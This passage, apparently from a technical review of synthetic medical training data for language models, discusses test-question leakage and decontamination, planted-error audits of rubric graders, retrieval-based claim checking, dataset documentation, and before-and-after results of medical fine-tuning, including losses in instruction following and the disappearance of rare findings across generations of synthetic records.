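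The judges also disagreed with each other. Among the open-ended cases modelled on MOOVE cases, Gemini marked 26 percent as containing a factual error and Gemma only 8 percent. They agreed more closely on the guideline questions, marking 14.0 and 13.1 percent. Both rates were higher than for the public questions (5.0 and 6.5 percent), which is surprising because the guideline questions have the best-supported labels in the synthetic data. The teacher wrote its final answers without the guideline, so its explanations may contain more mistakes. The judges may also have flagged correct advice that differed from what they had learned.

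### Finding test questions in the training data

Decontamination checks the training data for leaked test questions. Even if a leaked question is medically correct, a model trained on it may remember the answer, which makes its test score misleading.

The usual way to check for test questions in the training data is to search the training records for every n-gram (a sequence of n consecutive words or tokens) in those questions. Short n-grams produce many false matches because unrelated exam questions share stock phrases, while long ones miss copies with small edits. *Beyond Rephrasing* (2026), which describes a collection of synthetic textbooks, flags any document that shares at least one 13-gram with a test question. It treats the counts as upper limits on verbatim leakage because some overlaps are only partial.

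MeditronFO's developers used two steps to remove training records that overlapped with test questions. They first marked any record that shared eight consecutive tokens with a test question. They then aligned the two texts and removed the record only if their normalised difference was 0.5 or less, which keeps records that share only a stock phrase with a test question.

This removed 4,197 of 600,361 records (0.70 percent). Of these, 4,113 came from public datasets, including 2,856 that matched MedMCQA questions and 1,000 that matched PubMedQA, which has exactly 1,000 human-labeled items. Only 84 of the 384,076 synthetic records matched. A developer who combines public medical datasets without this step can therefore train a model on test questions.

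In *Medical Data Anneal*, researchers at Marin, an open project for developing language models, continued training a model on about 500 million tokens of medical questions and answers, going through the data four times. The model's average score on six biology and medicine sections of MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, rose from 59.9 to 72.1 percent, and its score on professional medicine rose from 55 to 79 percent. Yet it barely improved at predicting the text of PubMed abstracts, which suggests it had not learned a lot of medicine.

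The researchers then checked for shared 10-grams. One public collection, lavita-allprocessed, had an overlap score of 0.195 with MMLU, and some of its records repeated the details of patient cases. MedMCQA's score was only 0.01, and most of its matches were stock wording such as "Which of the following is the most appropriate next step". After decontamination, the average was 60.3 percent, and almost all of the gain was gone. Leakage may not explain all of that drop, because Marin also reports that the biology score fell sharply for an unknown reason while scores in the other categories were still very high.

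Matching word sequences can't find a test question that someone has reworded. Suppose a test question begins, "A 68-year-old woman who takes warfarin develops black stools after starting an antibiotic," and a training record begins, "After a course of antibiotics, a woman of 68 on warfarin notices black stools." The longest sequence they share is "black stools", so an 8-gram search finds nothing, although a model trained on the second question has in effect seen the first. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a report on a family of general-purpose models, also uses 8-grams and states that this search won't find paraphrased or translated questions.

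Rewording is a particular concern with synthetic data because language models routinely reword text. If the undisclosed training data of MeditronFO's teacher included medical test questions, the teacher could reproduce their content in new words. The 84 matches show that the teacher rarely copied test questions closely, but they are weak evidence about whether it paraphrased them.

Embeddings can help find paraphrases. An embedding model turns each text into a list of numbers, and texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. *Optimsyn* (2026) combines embedding similarity with 5-gram matching on medical benchmarks and removes records whose similarity to a test question is above a threshold. This threshold is hard to set in medicine. Two questions about bladder infections in pregnancy may differ only in that one patient is allergic to the usual antibiotic, which changes the right answer.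 A threshold low enough to catch real paraphrases could also discard the second question as a copy of the first.

Developers can test any method for finding benchmark questions in their training data by planting altered copies and counting how many it finds. In *OpenThoughts* (2025), a filter missed only 12 of 3,092 planted questions. However, the developers had tuned it on such alterations, and the questions came from mathematics, science and programming tests, so it might do worse on reworded patient cases. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) describes a larger test, with more than 10,000 variants made in 13 ways. The resulting four-stage pipeline removed only 20,671 training samples, about 0.09 percent of the total, but they matched questions from 22 of 30 benchmarks.

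### Errors that leave the score unchanged

Planted errors can also test the labels. The two answers in a Medical RewardBench pair usually differ in many ways, whereas Farrow, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Rubrics Fail*, added a single medical error to an answer and measured whether its rubric score fell.

Thirteen types of error were defined from published reports of models' mistakes and revised with clinicians. OpenAI's o3 answered 500 HealthBench questions. Two models then decided which types of error could apply to each answer, since an answer that mentions no drug can't contain a wrong dose. When both agreed, Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite inserted the error and left the rest of the answer unchanged. A program checked the size of the edit, and a judge model checked that the error was present and could affect the patient's care. This produced 1,921 pairs of original and altered answers from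 458 questions. GPT-4.1 scored both answers in each pair against HealthBench's physician-written rubric.

Five doctors, four medical students, two physiotherapists and a pharmacist checked 117 pairs, with two reviewers for each pair. In 80.3 percent of the reviews, they judged that the error could change the patient's diagnosis or treatment. In one pair, the original answer recommended pain relief such as acetaminophen or ibuprofen for a child's ear infection, and the edited version recommended aspirin. Both reviewers rejected this, and one pointed to Reye's syndrome, a rare and dangerous reaction to aspirin in children.

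The two reviewers agreed on 69.2 percent of pairs. Most of the disagreement involved four types of error: invented evidence, overconfidence, unsupported extra diagnoses and needless emergency referrals. These errors add to the right advice or overstate it without directly contradicting it. For the other nine types, the reviewers agreed on 84 percent of pairs.

Farrow and colleagues summarise the scores with a measure of discrimination:

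D = (share of pairs in which the original scores higher) + ½ × (share of ties)

A rubric that always scored the original higher would have a discrimination of 1, and one that chose at random would have 0.5. On HealthBench, the original scored higher in 31.1 percent of pairs, the edited answer in 11.2 percent, and 57.7 percent were ties, so discrimination was 0.599. The 11.2 percent suggests that some of the correct results were luck, because a grader whose scores vary at random will sometimes favour the original too.

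The table breaks down the HealthBench results by type of error. Each type had 18 reviews, and the second column gives the share in which the reviewer judged that the error could change care.

| Planted error | Could change care | Original scored higher | Tie | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advice to wait when care is urgent | 100% | 72.8% | 23.6% | 0.846 |
| Wrong treatment | 94% | 60.5% | 34.0% | 0.774 |
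| Treatment unsafe for this patient | 94% | 56.7% | 38.7% | 0.761 |
| Needless emergency referral | 72% | 46.6% | 41.8% | 0.675 |
| Critical step left out | 94% | 33.6% | 55.8% | 0.615 |
| Wrong diagnosis | 78% | 31.3% | 56.0% | 0.593 |
| Overgeneralised conclusion | 67% | 20.3% | 69.7% | 0.552 |
| Wrong dose | 100% | 19.9% | 68.5% | 0.541 |
| Overconfidence | 67% | 17.8% | 72.6% | 0.541 |
| Unsupported extra diagnosis | 72% | 19.0% | 66.8% | 0.524 |
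| Wrong threshold | 100% | 15.8% | 71.9% | 0.518 |
| Invented evidence | 50% | 18.8% | 65.6% | 0.516 |
| Failure to ask for information (6 pairs) | 56% | 0.0% | 67.0% | 0.335 |

The most worrying results are for wrong doses and thresholds, such as an incorrect blood-pressure target. Every reviewer thought these errors could change care, yet the rubrics were close to chance at telling answers that contained them from answers that didn't. The rubrics did much better on advice to wait when a patient needs urgent care, probably because HealthBench's physicians often wrote criteria about that.

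Leaving out all four disputed types of error raises discrimination only to about 0.62, if every remaining pair counts equally. One of those types, invented evidence, makes up more than a fifth of the pairs, and reviewers were split on whether it matters. Using other models also made little difference. Discrimination was 0.608 and 0.611 when two other models inserted the errors, and ties remained the most common outcome with two other graders.

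Two other benchmarks gave weaker results. Discrimination was 0.544 on LiveMedBench, which uses cases from online medical discussions, and 0.516 on HealthBench Professional, which contains clinicians' own questions. On HealthBench Professional, 89.2 percent of pairs were ties. Its rubrics average about two criteria per question, compared with more than eleven for the HealthBench sample, so they are less likely to cover the altered fact.

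### Why the rubrics miss wrong doses

A rubric catches an error only if one of its criteria depends on the altered fact. An answer meets a criterion such as "recommends acetaminophen for the pain" whether it gives a dose of 500 milligrams or 5,000. The physician who wrote the criterion may have assumed a sensible dose. To catch every such error, the rubric would need a criterion for each number an answer might contain, including numbers in advice the physician did not expect.

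A separate experiment supports this explanation. Farrow and colleagues used three kinds of rubric to score 490 pairs of correct and false answers from MedHallu, a test built from PubMedQA. The first was a fixed list of general criteria, such as medical accuracy. The second was a set of broad principles that a model wrote for each question. The third was a set of detailed factual criteria produced by RubricHub's method.

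| Grader | Fixed general list | Broad principles | Detailed facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 0.583 | 0.626 | 0.785 |
| Llama3-70B | 0.649 | 0.658 | 0.817 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.794 | 0.669 | 0.826 |

Detailed facts in the rubrics helped the weakest grader most, since it no longer had to rely on its own medical knowledge. Removing the factual criteria from the detailed rubrics lowered GPT-4.1's discrimination on the hardest pairs from 0.792 to 0.662 and raised ties from 3.6 to 39 percent. However, the model that wrote these rubrics could read the study abstract behind each question, and someone writing a rubric for a patient's question has no such abstract. A much simpler program that compared answers with the abstract did almost as well as the rubrics.

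The ties affect training as well as testing. When two answers differ only in a dose and get the same score, the optimiser receives no signal to favour the correct one. A developer who builds preference pairs from rubric scores and drops ties, as UltraMedical's developers did with GPT-4's scores, would discard the pair, leaving the dataset with no example of the difference between the two doses.

One remedy is to add a criterion for each known type of error. On a subset of HealthBench, a grader using such criteria detected 90.6 percent of the invented evidence, 86.4 percent of the needless emergency referrals and 61.8 percent of the wrong treatments. But the grader also flagged real studies as invented, particularly those published after its training data ended. Using the criterion for invented evidence as a training reward could therefore teach a model to avoid citing recent research.

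### Checking claims against outside evidence

A model can use retrieval to check an answer without anyone having to predict each error. It splits the answer into separate claims, turns each claim into a search query and checks whether the retrieved text supports the claim. Farrow and colleagues tried this on 380 pairs of HealthBench answers that the rubric had scored equally. They excluded errors of omission because the model cannot search for a claim that the answer does not make.

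The checker picked out the planted error as a claim in 88.7 percent of cases and marked it as unsupported in 87.5 percent of those. It therefore caught about 78 percent of errors that the rubric had missed entirely. It did especially well on invented evidence, wrong doses and extra diagnoses, which rubrics handle poorly.

But the checker also marked at least one claim as unsupported in 55.3 percent of the original answers. Nobody checked these flags independently, so some may point to real mistakes by o3. If most are false alarms, though, the method can't work as a filter by itself. Suppose 50 of 1,000 answers contain a dangerous error. The checker would catch about 39 of them and also flag about 525 of the other 950, so only about one in 14 flagged answers would contain one.

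It could still help decide what clinicians read first. A reviewer who sees the doubtful claim beside the retrieved evidence doesn't have to search the whole answer for a wrong number. Farrow and colleagues suggest using a more reliable medical source than general web search, which should also reduce the false alarms. For omissions, a physician's rubric is still better because it lists what the answer should contain.

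### What a user needs to repeat the checks

A hospital or research group that downloads a dataset can repeat these checks only if the developers recorded how they made it. Nazar and colleagues recommend stating which model produced each sample when AI was involved. A single "synthetic" label for a whole record isn't enough, because a model may have written only part of it. In MeditronFO, for example, gpt-oss-120b wrote all of a synthetic exam-style record but only the completion in a MedQA record.

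The origin of a label can also get lost as datasets are reused. Nazar and colleagues list PubMedQA as a dataset prepared entirely by hand, although a rule produced most of its labels. A user who trusts that description would have no reason to check the labels.

For each record, or for each batch made in the same way, a user needs the following:

| Information | What a user can do with it |
|---|---|
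| Source dataset or document, with its version and date | Find outdated advice and known test questions |
| Model that wrote the question, completion and label, with its settings | See where a model checked its own work |
| Full prompts for writing and judging | Rerun the step and see what the judge was told to reward |
| Filters, with their thresholds and the records they removed | Look for good records that a filter discarded |
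| Reviewers' professions, instructions and individual verdicts | Measure agreement and repeat the audit |

MeditronFO reports how many records each filter removed. From an initial 600,361, the filters removed 4,197 that matched test questions, 20,292 that were malformed and 41,984 for which the teacher model never reached the labelled answer, leaving 533,888. The decontamination program logs each record it removes alongside the test question it matched. Users can run the same search against a new medical benchmark before trusting a model's score on it.

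A dataset's documentation should cover reviewers' verdicts in as much detail as its filters. Nazar and colleagues recommend training the reviewers first, then having them score a trial sample and measuring their agreement, for example with Cohen's kappa. If agreement is poor, the instructions need rewriting before full scoring starts. They also suggest rating each record on clinical quality, logic, communication and safety, and removing any harmful record. MeditronFO's audit had a single clinician, so agreement between reviewers could not be measured. ClinAlign's physicians often disagreed, and a dataset that keeps only the majority choice doesn't show which examples they disputed. If the individual verdicts were included, users could send disputed records to a specialist or leave them out of training.

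## What training on these datasets achieves

With good documentation, users can check a dataset's records, but they can't determine what a model will learn from them. The most direct evidence comes from testing the same model before and after training on the dataset. Comparing two unrelated models mixes the effect of the data with differences in size, age and design.

### What counts as "before"

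Zhang and colleagues compared their 2024 models with Meta's general-purpose chat models on nine medical exams. Llama-3-8B-Instruct averaged 68.6, while their 8B model trained only on UltraMedical's medical data averaged 75.2 after supervised fine-tuning (SFT) and 76.6 after DPO. The gains were much smaller at 70B, where Meta's model averaged 82.7 and theirs averaged 84.6 after SFT and 85.6 after DPO.

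Zhang and colleagues started from the base Llama 3 models, which had learned to continue text but not to follow instructions, rather than from Meta's chat models. The 6.6-point gap after SFT is therefore the difference between the results of UltraMedical's training and Meta's, not strictly a before-and-after improvement.

Part of the gap probably comes from training on questions similar to those in the exams. UltraMedical includes training questions from three of the nine exams (MedQA, MedMCQA and PubMedQA). After SFT, the 8B model beat Meta's by an average of 9.1 points on those three and 5.4 points on the other six.

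Garcia-Gasulla and colleagues also trained raw models for Aloe, but they reported the raw models' scores too. After SFT, they merged each model with the official chat version by combining the changes that each kind of training had made to the raw model's parameters. The table shows average accuracy on four medical exams and the share of the merge weight given to Aloe's own training.

| Model | Raw | Official chat version | Aloe | Aloe's share of the merge |
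|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 64.1 | 67.2 | 67.9 | 45% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 77.4 | 80.8 | 80.9 | 20% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 68.7 | 67.0 | 70.4 | 92% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 81.0 | 80.3 | 82.5 | 88% |

Aloe outscored the official chat versions of Llama 3.1 by less than one point and those of Qwen 2.5, a model family from Alibaba, by 2.2 to 3.4 points. It outscored the raw Llama models by more than three points and the raw Qwen models by less than two. Qwen's chat versions scored lower on these exams than its raw models, so part of Aloe's lead over them comes from avoiding that loss.

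The Llama 70B result provides little evidence about the effect of Aloe's data, because Meta's version had 80 percent of the weight in the merge and the merged model's scores on MedQA and MedMCQA match that version's to two decimal places.

### One corpus, six base models

MeditronFO offers a cleaner comparison because Theimer-Lienhard and colleagues started from models that could already follow instructions, trained them on the same corpus and tested each one before and after. Apertus-70B's average rose from 48.35 to 54.56 on five medical benchmarks: HealthBench, MedQA, MedMCQA, PubMedQA and MedXpertQA, a harder exam that supplied no training questions.

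The next table gives the average on the four exams alone. OLMo and EuroLLM are fully open model families like Apertus, while Gemma 3 is an open-weight model from Google.

| Base model | Before | After | Change (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus-70B | 50.6 | 55.9 | +5.3 (4.2 to 6.4) |
| OLMo-2-32B | 52.1 | 57.0 | +4.9 (3.8 to 6.1) |
| Apertus-8B | 46.5 | 49.8 | +3.3 (2.1 to 4.5) |
| Gemma-3-27B | 58.7 | 59.3 | +0.6 (−0.3 to 1.4) |
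| EuroLLM-22B | 53.0 | 53.2 | +0.2 (−0.9 to 1.2) |
| EuroLLM-9B | 44.6 | 44.4 | −0.2 (−1.3 to 1.1) |

Three of the six models show no clear gain, and much of OLMo's gain may come from how it formats its answers. The scoring program looked for a letter after the word "Answer" and counted a response as wrong if it found none. It found none in 6.4 percent of the original OLMo model's responses, but in only 0.6 percent after training. With a less strict program, OLMo's gain shrank from 4.9 to 1.7 points, while EuroLLM-9B's small loss became a gain of 1.7 points. The Apertus results barely changed.

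Gemma had room to improve despite its flat result. Google's medical version of the same model, MedGemma-27B, averages 66.0 on these exams, 7.3 points above Gemma. Google hasn't disclosed MedGemma's training data, so outsiders can't tell what made the difference. The MeditronFO team trained Gemma at a tenth of the learning rate it used for Apertus, because Gemma is more sensitive to such settings. The lower rate may have limited what Gemma learned from the corpus.

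### Which parts of the corpus help

Theimer-Lienhard and colleagues retrained both Apertus models several times, each time leaving out one part of the corpus. Removing the public exam and patient questions caused the only clear drop in the exam average, 2.2 points for the 8B model and 3.4 for the 70B model. Removing the synthetic exam-style questions lowered the average by about one point at each size, even though it shortened training by 44 percent, compared with 23 percent for the public questions. Removing the guideline questions or the cases modelled on MOOVE changed the average by less than a point.

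Two training runs on the same full corpus differed by 0.65 points, so these smaller effects could be noise. The public questions also had an advantage because three of the four exams come from the same sources. Removing them lowered the 70B model's score by 5.7 points on MedQA but only 1.3 on MedXpertQA.

The developers also removed all three synthetic sets at once. The table compares the results for Apertus-70B. In the AutoMOOVE test, judge models compare two answers to a case, and the AutoMOOVE column gives the win rate against the untrained model.

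| Training data | Training steps | Exam average | HealthBench | AutoMOOVE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 0 | 50.6 | 39.4 | n/a |
| Public questions only | 163 | 54.1 | 49.1 | 84.6% |
| Full corpus | 725 | 55.9 | 49.3 | 89.1% |

Training on the public questions alone took less than a quarter of the training steps and produced about two-thirds of the exam gain and nearly all of the HealthBench gain. The rest may come from the synthetic questions or from the extra training. Repeating the public questions until both runs had the same number of steps would help separate the two explanations.

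These experiments test the effect of synthetic questions but not of synthetic answers, because every version of Apertus was trained on model-written answers. The teacher model, gpt-oss-120b, answered the public questions as well as the synthetic ones. Testing the effect of synthetic answers would require training on the same questions with answers written by people.

### Better answers or longer ones

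Apertus-70B gained ten points on HealthBench as its average answer grew from 3,250 to 5,061 characters. With the length adjustment described earlier, its score rose only from 35.7 to 40.3. Four of the six models still had a clear gain after the adjustment, but EuroLLM-22B's 3.5-point gain became a 3.3-point loss, and Gemma's 0.8-point gain became a 1.4-point loss.

The unadjusted gains came mainly from completeness, where scores rose by 19 to 32 points for four of the models. Accuracy rose by only 4 to 7 points for the same four, and communication quality fell for four of the six. The largest gains by topic included 20 to 25 points on emergency referrals, so some of the added text was clearly useful, but a flat deduction for length penalizes useful text and padding equally.

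A student may also have less to learn from a teacher that is only slightly better. The teacher, gpt-oss-120b, scored 59.9 on HealthBench with the same grader. Gemma scored 55.4 before training and gained almost nothing, whereas Apertus-8B started at 26.0 and gained 16.1 points. The gap between student and teacher can't be the whole explanation, because EuroLLM-22B started at about the same level as Apertus-70B and gained far less.

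UltraMedical's 8B model also did better than Meta's chat model on free-form clinical questions. On the K-QA test, it scored 0.72 for completeness, compared with 0.60 for Meta's model, and 0.09 for hallucination, compared with 0.19. The 70B model also hallucinated less than Meta's, but its answers were less complete. GPT-4 graded these answers, and UltraMedical had trained the models on GPT-4's writing, so the grader may have favoured a familiar style.

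### AutoMOOVE's simulated clinicians

AutoMOOVE uses 516 difficult cases that clinicians wrote for the MOOVE platform. Two models answer each case, and a judge model picks the better answer or declares a tie. The judge compares the answers in both orders, and if its choice changes with the order, the result counts as a tie. The win rate is the share of cases a model wins, with each tie counting as half a win. The main results use the majority vote of three judges.

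The best single judge's kappa of 0.583 with clinicians, given earlier, covers only comparisons on which the clinicians were unanimous. The majority vote scored 0.564 on the same comparisons. On all 1,325 comparisons, including disputed ones, the best judge's kappa with the clinicians' most common choice was 0.361, and a typical clinician's kappa with the other clinicians was 0.309. The judge therefore predicts clinicians' preferences about as well as another clinician does, but neither predicts them very well.

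Agreement is weakest on safety, both between the judge and clinicians and among clinicians themselves. Only three of the 1,325 comparisons included an answer from a MeditronFO model, so clinicians have hardly tested the judge on the answers it scores here.

| Base model | HealthBench change | After length adjustment | AutoMOOVE win rate over base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus-70B | +10.0 | +4.6 | 89.7% |
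| OLMo-2-32B | +15.0 | +9.1 | 81.9% |
| Apertus-8B | +16.1 | +6.1 | 74.2% |
| Gemma-3-27B | +0.8 | −1.4 | 71.0% |
| EuroLLM-22B | +3.5 | −3.3 | 59.2% |
| EuroLLM-9B | +15.3 | +8.0 | 50.7% |

Apertus-70B's result is the most convincing. The trained model's win rate under the best single judge was 89.1 percent overall and still 85.8 percent on the 88 cases where the old and new answers were of similar length. For Apertus-8B, the win rate fell from 75.3 percent overall to 59.5 percent on answers of similar length, though there were only 42 such cases. EuroLLM-9B's win rate ranged from 34.2 to 70.7 percent depending on the judge.

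Gemma's win rate of 71 percent is hard to reconcile with its lower length-adjusted HealthBench score. Training cases modelled on MOOVE's may explain some of the discrepancy, since they gave the models practice on the same kind of problem. When the developers left those cases out, Apertus-8B's win rate fell by about four points, but Apertus-70B's hardly changed.

The trained Gemma model had a win rate of 57.1 percent against MedGemma on AutoMOOVE, although it scored almost seven points lower on the exams. Apertus-70B's win rate against MedGemma rose from 2.6 percent before training to 35.8 percent after.

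### What the models lose

MeditronFO's training made four of the six models much worse at following explicit instructions, as measured by IFEval. The two Apertus models lost 20.5 and 31.4 points, Gemma lost 20.0, and EuroLLM-9B lost 17.6. EuroLLM-22B lost 5.5, and only OLMo improved, by 2.6. A hospital that needs every discharge summary in three sentences under fixed headings might find a model with such a large drop less useful than the original, even if its medical knowledge has improved.

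Both Apertus models also lost about ten points on ARC-Challenge, a test of school science. Some models appeared to gain on MMLU-Pro, a broad academic exam, but Theimer-Lienhard and colleagues attribute most of the gains to answer format. EuroLLM-22B gained 16.2 points while the share of its answers that the scoring program couldn't read fell from 40.7 to 2.0 percent.

Medical training doesn't always cause losses this large. MedGemma's IFEval score is only 1.3 points below Gemma's, and Google's paper on the model, *An open vision-language model for diverse medical applications*, also reports only minor losses on general tests. MeditronFO's corpus is entirely medical, whereas Aloe's developers used general data for a fifth of their training set and then merged the trained models with the official chat models.

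Zhang and colleagues added 190,000 general records to UltraMedical's 410,000 medical ones, and the 8B model trained on this mix did slightly better on the medical exams. Their models still lost some general ability compared with Meta's. The 8B model's score on grade-school mathematics fell from 79.6 to 75.9, and the 70B model's score on the broad exam MMLU fell from 82.0 to 77.2.

### SFT and DPO on clinical tasks

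Most of these results come from exams or general advice. *Fine-Tuning Methods for Large Language Models in Clinical Medicine* (Savage, Ma and colleagues, 2025) tested models on narrower tasks that a clinic might give them. The study fine-tuned Llama3-8B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct-v2 on each task, then applied DPO to the best fine-tuned version. Each table cell gives results for the original model, after SFT, and after SFT plus DPO.

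| Task | Measure | Llama 3 | Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognising a urinary tract infection in a case description | F1 | 0.63 / 0.98 / 0.95 | 0.73 / 0.97 / 0.97 |
| Answering exam questions without options | Accuracy | 7% / 28% / 36% | 22% / 33% / 40% |
| Summarising a discharge note | Score out of 5 | 4.11 / 4.21 / 4.34 | 3.93 / 3.98 / 4.08 |
| Sending a patient's message to a physician or an assistant | F1 | 0.55 / 0.58 / 0.74 | 0.49 / 0.52 / 0.66 |
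| Deciding whether a message is urgent | F1 | 0.81 / 0.79 / 0.91 | 0.88 / 0.87 / 0.85 |

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) was enough for the infection task, which used a fixed rule requiring both white cells in the urine and urinary symptoms. Direct preference optimization (DPO) helped with answering exam questions, writing summaries and choosing who should handle a message. It helped Llama judge urgency, but not Mistral. DPO needed two to four times as much computing time as SFT.

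Savage and colleagues suggest that SFT strengthens simple word associations, while DPO's wrong examples let a model recognise more complex patterns. Their results don't test this idea, and it fits the message tasks poorly. With only two labels, marking "physician" as right already implies that "assistant" is wrong, so the rejected answer adds no information. DPO may have helped because it trains directly on the gap between the two labels, or because it was an extra round of training. Savage and colleagues tuned the settings and length of each stage, so it is less likely that SFT stopped too early.

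The exam result is the strongest, because at least two physicians graded each of 410 answers and they agreed on 97.2 percent. The summary result is weaker because GPT-4 both wrote the preferred summaries and scored the outcome, while an older Llama model wrote the rejected summaries. DPO could have raised the score just by making the summaries sound more like GPT-4's. One physician supplied all the labels for the message tasks, so the models learned that physician's triage habits.

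These gains are larger than most others from DPO in medicine. UltraMedical's models gained about one point, and the preference training in *Hippocrates* slightly lowered exam scores. Savage and colleagues trained a separate model for each task instead of one general medical assistant. Their pairs for the exam and message tasks also differed only in a short final answer, so they had little of the mismatch in style that DPO exploited in the imaging experiments by Mohammadizadehsamakosh and colleagues.

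### What doctors preferred

Garcia-Gasulla and colleagues collected 669 health questions from Reddit and had the two larger Aloe models and their official counterparts answer them. Forty-nine doctors registered in Spain then made 695 choices between two answers without knowing which model had written each one.

No model won significantly more of the doctors' choices than another, but the models may still differ in quality. If the choices were spread evenly over the six pairings, each pairing had about 116, and a model needed to win roughly 60 percent of them for a significant result. Garcia-Gasulla and colleagues also suspect that the questions were easy enough for all four models to answer well.

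Safety training had a clearer effect on the larger models. In the jailbreaking test described earlier, the share of successful attacks fell from 14 to 8 percent for Qwen 72B and halved for Llama 70B. It fell only from 29 to 27 percent for the smaller Qwen model and rose for the smaller Llama model. On prompts about physical and mental health, the rate fell from 9 to 4 percent for Llama 70B but rose from 13 to 15 percent for Llama 8B.

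### Whether specialised data still help

General models have improved quickly since UltraMedical. *Medical Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2026) found that medical training still improved some small models. MedGemma-4B and BioMed-R1-8B scored about 17 and 20 percent higher than their base models in relative terms. But Qwen3-8B, which had no medical fine-tuning, had the highest average score in the comparison. A developer choosing a small model might therefore gain more from a newer base model than from medical data.

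Comparisons between MedGemma and Gemma suggest that medical training helps less as models get larger. *Evaluating Multi-Turn Multimodal Diagnostic Reasoning on Challenging Real-World Clinical Cases* (2026) found that the 4B MedGemma was more accurate than Gemma in most specialties, but the 27B version had no advantage in nephrology, neurology or radiology. The 27B MedGemma still outperformed two larger models, Llama 4 and Mistral Large 3, in *From Small to Large* (2026), where it answered 84.7 percent of 3,076 medical questions correctly.

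Results also vary by task. *Fine-Grained Japanese Clinical Named Entity Recognition* (2026) tested three pairs of medical and general models on picking out medical terms in Japanese text. One medical model did modestly better than its general counterpart, MedGemma and Gemma performed about equally, and Med42-70B did slightly worse than Llama-3.3-70B. The last comparison slightly disadvantages the medical model, because Med42 builds on an older version of Llama. *Generalist large language models in a specialized world* found that medical fine-tuning brought no notable benefit on Italian medical education exams.

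*Domain-Specific Jargon in Large Language Models* (2026) found that an 8B UltraMedical model did worse than its general-purpose counterpart on two tests of medical jargon and was more overconfident about medical terms. The paper's analysis suggests that fine-tuning made the model rely too heavily on components that respond to jargon, without reorganising its knowledge.

Most medical models also did no better than several general ones in *Benchmarking large language models for HIV medical decision support*, although MedGemma-27B often came second. The paper warns against concluding that medical fine-tuning doesn't work, because the models also differed in age, architecture and scale. The same warning applies to any ranking that includes a medical model but not the base model it was fine-tuned from.

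Giving a model evidence when it answers may help more than training it on more questions. *MedMeta* (2026) asked models to write the conclusion of a meta-analysis, a study that pools the results of earlier ones. Without source material, judge models rated MedGemma's conclusions higher than Gemma's. With it in the prompt, neither experts nor judge models found a significant difference. Aloe's results also suggest that evidence helps more. Training put its Llama 8B version only 0.7 points above Meta's chat model, while adding five retrieved examples to the prompt and pooling 20 answers raised that version's exam average from 67.9 to 77.5.

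Specialised data is therefore easiest to justify for small models that must run on a hospital's own computers, and for narrow tasks with local rules, such as sorting patients' messages. It is much harder to justify for a general medical assistant built on a large current model. MedGemma scores higher than Gemma on exams, which shows that medical training can still help a 27B model, but training on the open datasets hasn't produced as large a gain.

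None of these studies measured patient outcomes. Theimer-Lienhard and colleagues say they have no evidence about outcomes or performance in real clinical work, and Garcia-Gasulla and colleagues say prospective clinical trials are still needed. Savage and colleagues came closest to routine care by using real messages from patients at Stanford's clinics, but they measured whether the model agreed with a physician's label, not whether patients with urgent problems were seen sooner.

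## Missing diseases, skewed patients and false records

A medical model's average score can stay the same while its answers get worse for people with rare diseases, or for groups its training data describe poorly, because those people make up a small share of most tests. Synthetic data can make the answers worse by leaving out uncommon findings, exaggerating differences in disease rates between groups, or repeating false statements.

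### How a rare finding disappears

Suppose 1 percent of chest X-ray reports describe a collapsed lung, and a model generates reports with the same rate of collapsed lungs. If a developer trains a new model on 100 of these reports, the chance that none mentions a collapsed lung is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 37 percent. With 300 reports, it would be only 5 percent. The loss becomes hard to reverse if the new model then generates the training reports for the next one, because a model trained on no examples of collapsed lungs is unlikely to generate any. If each model trains on 100 reports from the previous one and reproduces the rate in that sample exactly, the finding has a 53 percent chance of being gone after two rounds and a 69 percent chance after four.

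A larger sample helps less if the generator favours common wording. Developers often set the temperature T below 1, which changes the probability p of each option to

p′ = p^(1/T) / Σ p^(1/T)

where the sum covers all the options. If "normal" has a probability of 0.99 and "collapsed lung" has 0.01, a temperature of 0.7 lowers the rare option to about 0.0014. Many developers also use nucleus sampling, which keeps only the most probable options that together reach a cut-off such as 95 percent. Here "normal" reaches the cut-off alone, so the generator would never write "collapsed lung", however many reports it produced. Real reports spread a finding over many words, so the loss is usually less abrupt.

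### Four generations of synthetic records

He, Xiang and colleagues (2026), in *AI-generated data contamination erodes pathological variability and diagnostic reliability*, studied repeated training with more than 800,000 synthetic data points, including clinical notes, X-ray reports and X-ray images. In each experiment, a first model learned from real records and generated a synthetic set. A fresh copy of the original pretrained model then learned only from that set and generated the next one. This process continued until four successive models had learned only from synthetic records. Starting from a fresh copy each time separates the effect of worsening data from the effect of longer training.

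The table shows the results for 790 hospital notes. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts a text, so lower is better. Each word total is the reported number of unique words divided by their reported share of all words.

| Text | Total words | Unique medical terms | Perplexity on real notes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real notes | 447,000 | 656 | 17 |
| First synthetic set | 260,000 | 464 | 81 |
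| Second | 274,000 | 379 | 214 |
| Third | 287,000 | 303 | 440 |
| Fourth | 288,000 | 222 | 787 |

The first synthetic set has 29 percent fewer medical terms than the real notes, but it is also 42 percent shorter, which may explain part of the drop. The later sets are slightly longer than the first but lose more than half of its medical terms.

In a separate experiment on radiology reports, masses, nodules and fractures had disappeared from the sampled reports by the fourth generation, but pneumonia, enlarged hearts and effusions (fluid around the lungs) remained. He and colleagues generated these reports with a temperature of 0.7 and a 95 percent cut-off, which probably sped up the loss.

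The abstract lists pneumothorax (a collapsed lung) and effusions as findings that vanish, but the results are less consistent. He and colleagues also trained models to write reports on 9,781 real chest X-rays. By one measure, detection of pneumothorax fell from 82 to 30 percent over four generations, and detection of effusions fell from 83 percent to almost zero. By another measure in the same experiment, the effusion rate stayed stable and the share of images reported as showing pneumothorax rose from 34.2 to 95.2 percent.

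He and colleagues interpret that rise as false detections. But the share of reports classified as normal also ended at 95.2 percent. If the program that counted pneumothorax ignored the word "no", a stock phrase such as "no pneumothorax" in nearly every report would explain both figures. The loss of masses, nodules and fractures is therefore better supported than that of effusions, which also remained common in the synthetic X-ray images.

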